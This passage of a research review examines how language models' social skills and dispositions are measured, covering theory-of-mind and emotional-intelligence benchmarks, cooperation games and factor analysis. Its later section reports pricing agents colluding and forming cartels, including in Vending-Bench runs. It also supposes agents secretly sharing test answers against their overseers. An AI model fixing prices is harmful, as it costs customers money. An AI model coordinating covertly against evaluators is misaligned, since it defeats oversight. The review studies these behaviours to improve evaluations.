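The comparison with Llama exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because Llama 3.1 is an older chat model and the Qwen3 models could already reason. The small models also had help from larger ones. GPT-4o judged the order of their reasoning, and o3 wrote the reference explanations used to score its content. Some of the improvement may have come from matching the larger models' standards for a good explanation.

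Six of the eight benchmarks were not part of the training material, so the models learned more than the answers to one test. They cover everyday social knowledge, emotions, motives, beliefs about beliefs and white lies. But all eight use multiple-choice questions, and none requires the model to reply to a person, share money or work in a team. In SI-Bench, models that analysed conversations better than a human expert wrote worse replies, so improving on these tests may not make a model better at conversation.

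Wu and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning on social questions can teach narrow patterns. Their example is ToM-RL, an earlier project that trained models on theory-of-mind questions. o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87% to 88% on its public questions, far above their results on the new ones. Qwen3-8B scored 73% on the public questions, slightly better than the larger Qwen3-32B at 71%. High scores on such a set could reflect familiarity with its templates.

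### Training models to converse and cooperate

*Sotopia-RL* (2025) comes closer to actual social behaviour by training models in conversations where each participant has a goal. A reward given only at the end makes it hard to tell which remarks helped and which did harm, so the researchers scored each remark separately on several dimensions. They used these scores to train a reward model, which then guided reinforcement learning.

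The resulting agents did better on all the study's tasks than those from Sotopia-π, the previous best method. Such training can improve how models pursue social goals in simulated conversations. Finding out whether people would also prefer to deal with these agents requires testing them with people.

Other researchers have fine-tuned models to make moral decisions. Tewolde and colleagues point out that this makes agents cooperative only if developers and users adopt it. Competition may also work against it, since agents that learn separately to maximise their own results in one-off dilemmas tend to defect. Tewolde and colleagues therefore studied contracts and similar arrangements instead.

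### Reasoning that resembles a conversation

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) link reasoning and social skill more closely. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, they propose that reasoning models solve problems by simulating a discussion between several points of view. They compared chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, with those of chat models on 8,262 problems, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for features of conversation such as asking and answering questions, changing perspective and reconciling opposing views.

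Among chains of thought of similar length, R1's were 34 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain questions with answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. In one sentence-rewriting task, R1's chain of thought included an objection that a suggestion added an idea missing from the original, followed by a different word. V3 produced suggestions with little such disagreement.

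Dialogue-like reasoning seems to help models solve problems. Kim and colleagues trained small models on an arithmetic puzzle and rewarded only correct answers in the right format, yet the models began to question themselves and change perspective. Models first trained on dialogue-like reasoning also improved faster than those first trained on monologues.

But an inner dialogue lacks most of what makes dealing with people difficult. All its voices come from one model, have the same information and work towards the same answer, so none of them can keep a secret, misunderstand a message, take offence or gain at another's expense. Kim and colleagues measured success on reasoning problems, where disagreement is useful because it exposes mistakes. A model can learn to argue with itself without learning when to trust a stranger or how to comfort a friend. R1's reasoning contained a lot of simulated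 discussion, yet it never cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma or public goods game.

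## Whether social skill is a separate dimension

Models that do well on one social test often do badly on another. Social skill could be a single ability that current tests measure badly, or several abilities with little in common.

In statistical terms, social skill is a separate dimension if social tests still correlate with one another after researchers remove the effect of general capability. A low correlation between a social test and a mathematics test doesn't show this, because a badly made social test would correlate weakly with every test, including other social tests.

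### Three possible structures

One way to remove the effect of general capability is to calculate a partial correlation. If *X* and *Y* are scores on two social tests and *G* is a measure of general capability, the partial correlation of *X* and *Y* is

(*r<sub>XY</sub>* − *r<sub>XG</sub>r<sub>YG</sub>*) / √((1 − *r<sub>XG</sub>*²)(1 − *r<sub>YG</sub>*²)),

where each *r* is the ordinary correlation between the two scores in its subscript. Suppose both social tests correlate with general capability at 0.7. If they correlate with each other at 0.49, the partial correlation is 0, so general capability accounts for everything they share. If they correlate with each other at 0.7, it is about 0.41, and something else must connect them. That could be social skill, but it could also be something trivial, such as a shared multiple-choice format.

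The table shows what three possible structures predict once general capability is out of the way.

| Pair of tests | One general factor | A distinct social factor | Several unrelated social abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests of the same social ability | 0 | Above 0 | Above 0 |
| Tests of two different social abilities | 0 | Above 0 | 0 |
| A social test and a mathematics test | 0 | 0 | 0 |

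Researchers need at least two tests of each social ability to distinguish a single general factor from several unrelated social abilities. With only one test of each, both explanations predict no remaining correlation between the tests after accounting for general ability.

### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis does the same job for many tests at once:

1. Researchers give the same tests to many models and put all the scores on a common scale.
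2. They calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
3. They look for a single hidden quantity, or factor, that would account for as much of these correlations as possible. Each test's loading is its correlation with the factor.
4. They remove the factor's effect and look for another factor in what remains.
5. They stop when the next factor is no larger than one they would find in random numbers.

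Principal component analysis, a close relative, looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. If there are *k* tests and every pair correlates at *r*, the first component captures

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

of the variation. Five tests that all correlate at 0.875 would therefore have a first component of 90%.

Neither method can find a social factor in a collection without social tests. Researchers name each factor by looking at which tests load on it, and they can be wrong.

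### Small samples and unreliable tests

Yadav and colleagues' finding that capability does not predict cooperation comes from a correlation of 0.16 over eight models. To calculate the uncertainty, statisticians first convert the correlation to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* independent models. Here *z* is 0.161 and the standard error is 0.447, so the 95% interval for *z* runs from −0.715 to 1.038. Converted back, the interval for the correlation is about −0.61 to 0.78. The study therefore can't rule out that capable models are much better at this kind of teamwork, or much worse.

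Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the eight models as independent. Yadav and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI and two from Google, and models from one developer share data and methods and are often built from the same earlier model. If the eight models provided only as much information as four independent ones, the interval would run from −0.95 to 0.97.

Unreliable tests cause a different problem. A test's reliability is roughly the correlation between its scores and those from an equivalent version of the same test. Random error in either test shrinks the correlation between them:

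observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Suppose social skill and general capability truly correlate at 0.8. If the capability test has a reliability of 0.9 and the social test 0.4, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.36 = 0.48. The two abilities would look largely separate although they are closely related. Social tests are particularly prone to low reliability because many have few questions or rely on a judge whose ratings are noisy.

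### The general factor in model benchmarks

Large collections of benchmarks clearly show a general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, using data from Artificial Analysis. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76 on it.

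Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a weaker pattern across benchmarks created in 2023 or later, where the first component captured about half of the variance. Epoch AI also found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories, so the subject of a test made only a modest difference.

These analyses provide little evidence about social skill. The benchmarks that dominate Epoch AI's first component test science, mathematics, coding, puzzles and games, and none mainly tests dealing with people. Artificial Analysis's index has no social category either.

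The neuropsychological tests in the study by Haznitrama and colleagues show how such a collection of benchmarks can fail to measure an ability. Across ten models, the average score on the study's tests of abstract reasoning, spatial search and rule switching correlated at 0.86 with the average score on 11 standard benchmarks. But scores on one of the tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. Social skill could similarly be missing from the general factor without anyone noticing.

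A large first factor can appear even if no single ability lies behind all the scores, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and this creates correlations between unrelated skills. Suppose a researcher tests equal numbers of old and new models, and skill at comforting people is unrelated to skill at solving equations within each generation. If the new models average four standard deviations higher on both skills, measured within a generation, the correlation across all the models is 0.8.

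*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found signs of this effect. Across 19 models, from Llama 2 to the early reasoning models, one component explained 90% of the variance on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and code. On four of those tests, one component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer links the decline to specialised reasoning models. However, the later group had only four models, too few to establish a second factor.

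Model size can have the same effect as release date. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted several statistical models to scores from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor in ordinary factor analysis seemed to reflect size. A statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores fitted better and no longer had this dominant factor. If "general capability" in a study mostly means size, controlling for it doesn't remove other things that make a model good at tests in general, and these could still make scores on social tests correlate.

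### One social test and nine academic ones

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) made the best-known claim that social skill is separate, in *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*. They tested 13 models on SESI, a set of 500 multiple-choice questions based on real requests for advice from a Reddit forum on relationships, and used the five most popular replies to each post to decide the correct answer. In one example, a roommate's boyfriend has been staying in the flat for over a month and going through the poster's belongings. The correct answer is to check the lease, involve the landlord if necessary and consider a lock for the bedroom door.

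GPT-3.5 did best on SESI, choosing the right answer 55.2% of the time, slightly ahead of the more capable GPT-4 at 54.4%. Xu and colleagues found that SESI scores correlated less with nine academic benchmarks than those benchmarks did with one another, and concluded that social intelligence is distinct from academic intelligence.

Across 12 of the models, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.53 between SESI and the academic exam MMLU, which is low only in comparison with the 0.91 between MMLU and a set of reasoning tasks. The 95% interval for the SESI correlation is about −0.06 to 0.85. One old base model scored 0.4% on SESI, although guessing among four options would give 25%, so it probably failed to give usable answers. Without that model, the SESI correlation rises to about 0.65.

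The answer key may also have lowered the correlation. GPT-3.5, which got the highest score, had turned the popular replies into the correct answers and written some of the wrong ones. It may have recognised its own phrasing, which would have given it an advantage over GPT-4 unrelated to social skill.

SESI scores also depend on disposition. The most common error was superficial friendliness, such as recommending tolerance no matter how serious the harm. Six models all scored higher when told they had a disagreeable personality than when told they had an agreeable one. Llama 2 70B, for instance, rose from 47% to 52%. A short instruction in the prompt hardly changes what a model understands about people, so part of the score must reflect how accommodating the model is by default.

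Whatever the size of these correlations, a single social test can't show that social tests have something in common.

### Whether social tests agree with one another

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, came closer to the statistical definition. They gave 48 open models 22 sets of questions on theory of mind and 16 on pragmatics, meaning what speakers intend beyond their literal words. Across models, average accuracy on the two subjects correlated at 0.68.

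The researchers then tried to predict each model's pragmatics score from its size, whether it had been fine-tuned, and either its theory-of-mind score or its score on two language tests, one on grammar and one on whether one sentence follows from another. The theory-of-mind score was more useful than the language scores, so the connection between theory of mind and pragmatics goes beyond basic competence in English.

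This result may reflect only general capability, because the comparison did not include tests of mathematics, science or knowledge. Tsvilodub and colleagues also controlled for size only coarsely, sorting models into three classes, the smallest of which ran from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Within that class, the models with high theory-of-mind scores may simply be the larger ones. The comparison also did not account for model family, and all the social tests were multiple-choice.

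Many tests of theory of mind cover only part of it. According to *Theory Trace Card* (2026), psychologists usually divide theory of mind into several components, and false-belief tasks test only the cognitive one. They leave out understanding feelings, sensitivity to social context and using this knowledge to guide behaviour. A factor found using false-belief tasks alone would therefore be narrow.

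Agreement is much weaker between tests of understanding emotions and tests of replying to people. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in Chinese and English on FACET, a set of 480 items. Some items had correct answers and asked models to recognise emotions, predict them, or judge how serious a crisis was. In others, models replied to a person in an emotional situation, and each model received an Elo score based on pairwise comparisons of the replies.

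In both languages, GPT-5 ranked second of nine models on the questions with correct answers, but its replies ranked last in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi K2 scored below average on the questions, but its replies ranked second in Chinese and first in English. Across the nine models, the correlation between question scores and reply scores, calculated from the published averages, is about −0.25 in Chinese and −0.08 in English. The interval for the Chinese figure runs from −0.78 to 0.50, so a moderate positive relationship is possible, but a very strong one is unlikely unless the scores are unreliable.

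One of the Chinese conversations shows what GPT-5 did wrong. A woman had cooked a candlelit anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The model Doubao wrote about her unspoken hurt. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then offered communication frameworks and a list of possible solutions. Lv and colleagues found that replies with stock phrases of sympathy generally scored lower.

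Together with the 0.97 correlation between the original EQ-Bench and MMLU, and the weak link between analysis and replies in SI-Bench, this suggests that recognising emotions in a text may be close to general capability, while replying well depends on something else.

Replying well may not be a single ability either. The models mostly ranked in a similar order on the five aspects of interaction in FACET, which suggests either that the aspects share a common factor or that the judges' overall impression of a model influenced every rating. But in English, GPT-5 had the least natural replies of the nine models and the second-best score for regulating emotions.

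### A single scale for games with communication

Another approach is to test whether one number can predict which models do well in many social situations. Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026), in *Communicate-Predict-Act*, had eight models play 928 matches across five games, with two to five players per match. The games involved forming coalitions, agreeing on a shared choice, preserving a common resource, surviving a contest of alliances and betrayal, and picking the highest number that nobody else picks. In every round, the players exchanged messages, predicted each other's moves and then acted.

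The researchers gave each model a single Elo rating and measured how well the ratings predicted which of two models would do better, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The single rating scored 0.67, and adding a separate adjustment for each game raised this only to 0.69. Giving each model up to seven separate skills, with weights that vary by game, produced scores between 0.67 and 0.70.

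This is evidence against models having several unrelated social abilities, at least in these games. But the single scale is rough. GPT-5 had the highest rating (1603) and Mistral Small 3 the lowest (1420), yet Mistral did better than GPT-5 about a quarter of the time. GPT-5 also ranked fourth in the game about agreeing on a shared choice.

The scale could measure general capability instead of social skill. Shoresh and colleagues did not compare the ratings with academic scores, but the order looks like a ranking by general capability, with GPT-5 and the three largest open models in the top four places. The best evidence for a social element is that the models differed much less when the researchers removed the messages. Analytical skill alone should have helped in both versions, although writing good messages also takes general language ability.

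A model's behaviour in a match predicted the result better than its rating did. The researchers measured seven kinds of behaviour, such as how accurately a player predicted others' moves and how much its messages influenced them. Predictions based on differences in these measures scored 0.75, even for models the researchers had left out when fitting the weights. With separate weights for each game, the score was 0.82.

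Influence and being predictable to others mattered most, while planning and predicting others' moves mattered least. The influence rating may partly measure success itself, though, because GPT-5 mini based it on the messages and the other players' later reasoning in the same match, and a player who has just persuaded everyone else is already close to winning. Assertiveness helped in some games and hurt in others, so no single level of it counts as good social skill.

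A model's cooperation rate raises the same difficulty. The models Affonso tested were similar in strategic ability but differed widely in how often they cooperated, and cooperating more often is not always better play. Even if factor analysis showed that willingness to cooperate is a consistent trait of models, it would be more like a personality trait than an ability.

### Eleven dimensions set by experts

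Researchers can also define the structure before they test any model. In *NICE*, Qi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combined theories of human social intelligence with the judgement of 23 experts to define four categories (cognition, interaction, learning from experience, and norms) and 11 dimensions, such as communication, managing relationships and moral judgement. Each of the test's 137 questions presents a situation in a Chinese setting with three possible responses, and an answer is correct only if the model ranks all three in the right order.

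Five models from 2026 averaged 75.1%, compared with 70.4% for 14 people. Communication was the weakest dimension for every model and the only one on which people clearly did better. The order of the models was also nearly reversed:

| Model | All questions | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 36.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.7% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 72.5% | 44.4% |
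| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.1% | 50.0% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that communication is a relatively independent skill, but the communication score comes from only 12 questions. The 13.9 percentage point gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 amounts to fewer than two questions. Running each model three times makes its score on those 12 questions more precise but doesn't show how the model would do on others.

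The results within the communication dimension were also inconsistent. Claude answered every question about conversations with several turns correctly, while Qwen got them all wrong. On nonverbal communication, Qwen got every question right, and Claude and GPT-5.5 got every question wrong. One of these questions, about a first meeting, included a 180-degree bow as a possible response. Most people ranked it as the worst option, but Claude and GPT-5.5 always ranked it second, and GPT-5.5 explained that it was polite. Twelve questions spread over six narrower skills are too few to tell whether these results reflect different abilities or a few unusual questions.

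The 11 dimensions are a well-developed hypothesis about social skill, based on experts' judgments of which abilities are important and distinct. Those judgments don't show whether models' scores group in the same way. Five models are far too few to find 11 dimensions, and Haznitrama and colleagues required data on more than 100 for their factor analysis.

### Intelligence and social skill in people

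Psychologists have studied the same question in people, using much larger samples. Scores on different cognitive tests almost always correlate positively, and according to Krakauer, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance. This component is general intelligence in the statistical sense, but it is still controversial whether it is also a single cause in the mind.

People's scores on ability tests of emotional intelligence are related to their general intelligence but not fully explained by it. In *Emotional intelligence is a second-stratum factor of intelligence* (2014), MacCann, Joseph and colleagues found that these tests form their own group beneath general intelligence, much as tests of reasoning or knowledge do. The overlap is small for recognising emotions in faces and voices, which had an average correlation of 0.19 with intelligence in a 2020 meta-analysis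 by Schlegel and colleagues.

Teamwork provides stronger evidence of a separate skill, because researchers can measure what a person adds to a group. In *Team Players* (2021), Weidmann and Deming randomly assigned people to several teams and predicted each team's performance from its members' individual ability at the tasks. Some people consistently made their teams do better than predicted. These people scored higher on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, but not on an intelligence test. This fits Riedl and Weidmann's later finding that working with AI is a separate ability from working alone.

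Results for whole groups are more controversial. *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) studied 699 people in small groups and found that groups good at one task tended to be good at others. This general ability was only weakly related to members' intelligence, but it was related to their social sensitivity and to how equally they took turns speaking. *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) instead found that members' intelligence explained most of the differences between groups.

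Intelligence also affects cooperation. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) grouped people by intelligence score and had them play repeated games. The higher-scoring groups came to cooperate much more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting brings a gain now and a loss later. The incentive-following account predicts the same for models.

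### Why models may differ from people

Research on people doesn't settle whether social skill is a separate dimension in models, because correlations between test scores arise differently in models. Krakauer points out that people in a psychological study are a sample from a natural population, while developers design each model to improve on earlier ones. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers optimise them for known benchmarks. These conditions can make scores on different tests rise together even without a common ability.

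Models also struggle with different things than people do. In the study by Haznitrama and colleagues, people searching for hidden tokens mainly struggled to remember where they had already looked. Models had the full record of their search and still failed to use it. The versions of the tests that were harder for people were also harder for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but for the other eight models the relationship was close to zero or negative. A test that measures social sensitivity in people may therefore measure something else in a model.

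A developer can also create a factor that has no human equivalent. Besides the general component, Epoch AI found a smaller second one of borderline statistical significance. Models at one end of it were good at acting as agents on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five most extreme models at that end were all Claude models, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI interprets this component as reflecting what Anthropic chose to work on.

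Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. Models may have one deep ability that improves everything, or developers may improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Under the second explanation, social skill would rise with mathematical skill as long as developers worked on both, and would become a separate dimension once some developers stopped working on both.

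## What capability evaluations should measure and report

Social skill can be worth reporting separately even if it mostly rises with general capability, because users need to know which models are exceptions. A more basic problem is that some social tests measure what a model can do, while others measure what it tends to do. A single score that mixed the two would be hard to interpret.

### Ability and disposition

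A good theory-of-mind test measures an ability. A model that infers people's beliefs more accurately is better equipped for any task that involves people, including deceiving them. A cooperation rate mostly measures how inclined a model is to cooperate, and no single rate is best in every game. Always cooperating works well with a partner who does the same, but it loses points to one who always defects.

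Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express this difference mathematically. For ability, they use the same kind of item response curve as Riedl and Weidmann, in which more ability always helps. For dispositions, which the researchers call propensities, they multiply two such curves:

*A* × σ(*k*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*k*(*u* − θ)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

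Here θ is the strength of a tendency, *l* and *u* are the limits of the range that suits the task, *k* sets how sharply success changes at those limits, and *A* scales the result so that its maximum is 1. Success becomes unlikely if θ is far below *l* or far above *u*. If a task has no upper limit, the formula becomes the one for ability.

One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A model that is too cautious takes the $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500. Only a model with a moderate attitude to risk chooses the 50% chance of $30, which is worth the most on average.

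Cooperation seems to fit the same formula, although Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did not test this. The suitable range depends on the game. In the harmony game, no amount of cooperation is too much, but in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a player who only wants points should not cooperate at all.

In one study, researchers prompted 12 models to show tendencies such as risk aversion and introversion at seven levels. In most cases, the measured level had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the prompted level. Without such a prompt, the models differed widely. On a scale from −3 (strongly risk-seeking) to 3 (strongly risk-averse), Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 and Llama 3.3 scored 0.78, although both come from Meta. A disposition score therefore describes a model under particular instructions, and evaluators should report both the default score and how far prompts can change it.

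Information about a model's propensities also improved predictions of which questions it would answer correctly on unfamiliar exams, but only by 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in social settings, which they have not yet studied.

For cooperation, the goal in the prompt even determines what the rate measures.

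| Goal in the prompt | Type of game | What a low cooperation rate suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Defecting pays | Self-interest or distrust by default |
| Earn as much as possible | Defecting pays | The model followed its instructions |
| Earn as much as possible | Cooperating pays | The model misjudged the game or its partner |
| Earn as much as possible for the group | Defecting pays the individual | The model misunderstood the game or ignored its instructions |

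### Cooperation at other people's expense

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which they buy for $1. One hundred customers will pay up to $2 and always choose the cheaper shop. If both shops charge $2, each sells to half the customers and makes a profit of $50. If one lowers its price to $1.90, it sells to everyone and makes $90. The other shop then has a reason to go lower, and the price falls towards $1.

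This is a social dilemma for the shops, which cooperate by keeping the price at $2. Their cooperation makes customers pay almost $100 more in total. A benchmark that counted all cooperation as good would therefore give its highest score to shops that fix prices.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in Bertrand competition, where sellers compete by setting prices. Some agents saw both sellers' recent prices and set one price each period. When they competed with agents of the same kind, they kept prices well above the competitive level. Other agents saw only a summary of their own past profits and chose a set of prices, with a probability for each, for the next 25 periods. When these agents competed with each other, prices moved towards the competitive level.

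The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate one cause. But it shows that a model's tendency to keep prices high depends on what information it receives and how often it acts. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditing the model and its prompt is not enough.

The prompt still has a large effect. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Fish and colleagues in which agents reached high prices without being told to collude, and small changes in wording altered how high the prices went. When the researchers inserted worries about a price war into the agents' reasoning, prices rose. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), telling the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the sellers' cost. Testing these agents with only one prompt could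 easily lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate the danger.

Agents that can send messages may also form explicit cartels. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, describes a simulated market in which each agent was told to maximise its own profit and could use a chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to fix prices. One seller wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle".

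Similar behaviour appears in Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business and tries to make as much money as possible. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Claude Fable 5 competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Breaking that promise made it an unreliable partner but was good for customers.

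A benchmark that ranks models only by final balance rewards cartels whenever they are profitable. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 engaged in price cartels less than earlier Claude models and scored worse on the benchmark. Better behaviour may have reduced its earnings, but it can't fully explain the weaker results, because Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test of spatial reasoning. Publishing the number of cartels next to the balance would at least let readers see how a model made its money.

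Agents could also coordinate against the people who run them, for instance by secretly sharing the answers to a test that each was meant to take alone. Such agents would look like good team members if evaluators measured only their ability to organise. Evaluators therefore have to record who gains and who loses from cooperation, including people outside the game.

### Official and laboratory frameworks

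Tewolde and colleagues found two multi-agent entries on popular leaderboards, one of which is Vending-Bench. Broader frameworks for describing AI devote more space to social skill than these leaderboards do.

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, rate AI from 1 to 5 in nine areas, including social interaction. The social interaction scale has seven dimensions. Three describe the social context: whether the system has a body, remembers earlier interactions and has a stable identity. The other four are communication, handling emotions, perceiving social cues and solving social problems.

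GPT-4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, both received level 2, although their strengths are almost opposite. GPT-4o has a good social memory but no body, while AIBO has a body and basic perception but is worse at solving social problems. A single level doesn't show this difference. It also counts the lack of a body against a system that people may only want for written conversation.

Experts assigned these levels by judging example systems, partly because few benchmarks cover the full range of social interaction. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* notes that many researchers may disagree with the levels and that they describe AI in November 2024. They are therefore no guide to the models of late 2026. The accompanying text is also too sweeping in places, such as where it states that AI lacks theory of mind. Models from 2024 could already pass many theory-of-mind tests, though not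 reliably.

The OECD (2026) has since matched its indicators to the requirements of occupations. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, jobs that depend heavily on judgement and social interaction showed larger gaps between what AI can do and what the work requires. If the social rating is outdated and too low, these gaps will look larger than they are.

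Google DeepMind's framework relies on testing instead of expert ratings. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties, including social cognition. It divides social cognition into perceiving social cues, theory of mind, and social skills such as cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. A system's score in each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms on the same tasks, out of a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school.

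The framework is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available tests of social cognition. In an announcement with the same title as the paper, Google listed social cognition among the five abilities that most lack good evaluations and invited the public to design new ones.

Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system can do and leave what it tends to do for separate study. Both are necessary because, under their list of skills, a model that got better at deceiving people would score higher on social cognition. Only a test of what it tends to do would show whether it deceives people without being asked.

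*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents tests for 28 dispositions, including cooperativeness, competitiveness and altruism. It treats cooperativeness and competitiveness as separate traits, since a player in a team sport needs both. Each question describes a situation with three possible actions, one of which is wrong for reasons unrelated to the disposition.

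GPT-4o wrote the questions, and GPT-5.1 then judged, without seeing the intended answer, which levels of the disposition would lead to the right choice. Its answer matched the intended range exactly on 30.5% of the 8,374 usable questions, and came within one level at both ends on 83.2%. This shows only that one model could roughly recover the intended range from another model's questions. Romero and colleagues have not yet scored any AI system with the battery. Even a model that picks the cooperative action in a questionnaire might still defect in a game.

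### Arguments for and against separate reporting

The best argument for reporting social skill separately is that users can't infer it from the scores they already have. For example, a company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with the more capable GPT-5 Mini would have got a model that cooperated far less in Affonso's games. If the company used the model to negotiate repeatedly with the same suppliers, the drop in cooperation could matter more than a better mathematics score.

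Scores change with the prompt, the partner and the version of the model, which is a good reason not to publish a single number. These changes are themselves useful information. Someone about to deploy a pricing agent, for example, should know that a sentence in the prompt can determine whether it keeps prices high. Random variation is a separate problem, which evaluators can reduce with more questions and more runs.

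People also disagree about what good conduct is. A reply that one annotator finds charming may seem insincere to another, and generosity towards a partner can be disloyal to the user the model represents. Human behaviour doesn't resolve this disagreement. In the research that Affonso cites, people cooperated in about 37% of one-off prisoner's dilemmas, so a model that always cooperates and one that never does are both unlike the average person.

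Evaluators can avoid part of this disagreement by describing behaviour without grading it. For example, they can report that a model proposed a minimum price in 9 of 12 runs, and leave a regulator and a shareholder to each decide what to think of it. Replies to people in distress are harder to describe this way, because the quality of a reply depends on how the person receives it.

A separate score would not help users if every model gave the same answers, and this objection may become more important with time. Recent models already tend to defect in one-off dilemmas, and the leading reasoning models all cooperated in the harmony game. So far, however, models have converged more clearly in ability than in disposition. The 25 models Affonso tested were much more alike in coordination and strategic depth than in cooperation. Evaluators could drop a test of ability once every leading model passes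 it, but they should keep checking dispositions, because a developer can change them from one release to the next.

These are reasons to report a profile rather than a single social score. The profile would list abilities, such as theory of mind, separately from dispositions, such as willingness to cooperate with a stranger or join a cartel. Developers could publish it in the system card, the report on testing and safety that usually accompanies a new model.

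### How to design the tests

To measure the effect of reasoning, evaluators should test the same model with thinking on and off. If the model always thinks, they can compare its lowest and highest levels of effort. If they compare a reasoning model with an older chat model instead, they may attribute the effects of other training changes to reasoning. Evaluators should also report how many answers reached the length limit, so that readers don't mistake unfinished answers for bad ones.

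Evaluations should include games where cooperating gives the higher payoff and games where it doesn't, and report the results for each separately. If a test has equal numbers of both, a model that always chooses the more profitable action will cooperate in 50% of games, and so will a model that chooses at random. The first model's separate rates are 100% and 0%, while the random model's are both 50%. With only the combined rate, evaluators could mistake a model that follows incentives for one that is moderately willing to cooperate, or mistake a confused model for either of these.

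A comprehension check keeps evaluators from mistaking a model's confusion about the rules for kindness or greed. Evaluators can use the harmony game as a check, or ask what each player would earn from a particular pair of choices. The questions are best asked in separate runs, because answering them can change how a model plays. For the same reason, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* tested each chat model 39 times per condition without asking for explanations and another five times with them. It also helps to give the choices neutral labels and list them in random order, since a model may favour the first option.

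Every model should face the same varied set of partners, including fixed scripts, copies of itself and models from other developers. Otherwise a model can look uncooperative because its partners were. Tewolde and colleagues point out that in games like these, a model's performance is meaningful only relative to the other players. In their public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff when all six models were equally common, but ranked second from last after the researchers simulated a population in which successful models became more common.

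Tests for collusion also need varied partners, because pairing only identical agents would miss two pricing patterns. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that pairing a large model with a small one could strengthen collusion, because the large model set a high price and the small one followed. In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, some agents in mixed markets set a high price that their rival regularly undercut, which could keep both sellers' prices above cost.

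Evaluations should include some human partners. Models trained on similar text may coordinate through shared conventions that people don't have, so success with other models may not carry over to people. Scripts that simulate people are a poor substitute because they can't be persuaded, lose patience or change their minds.

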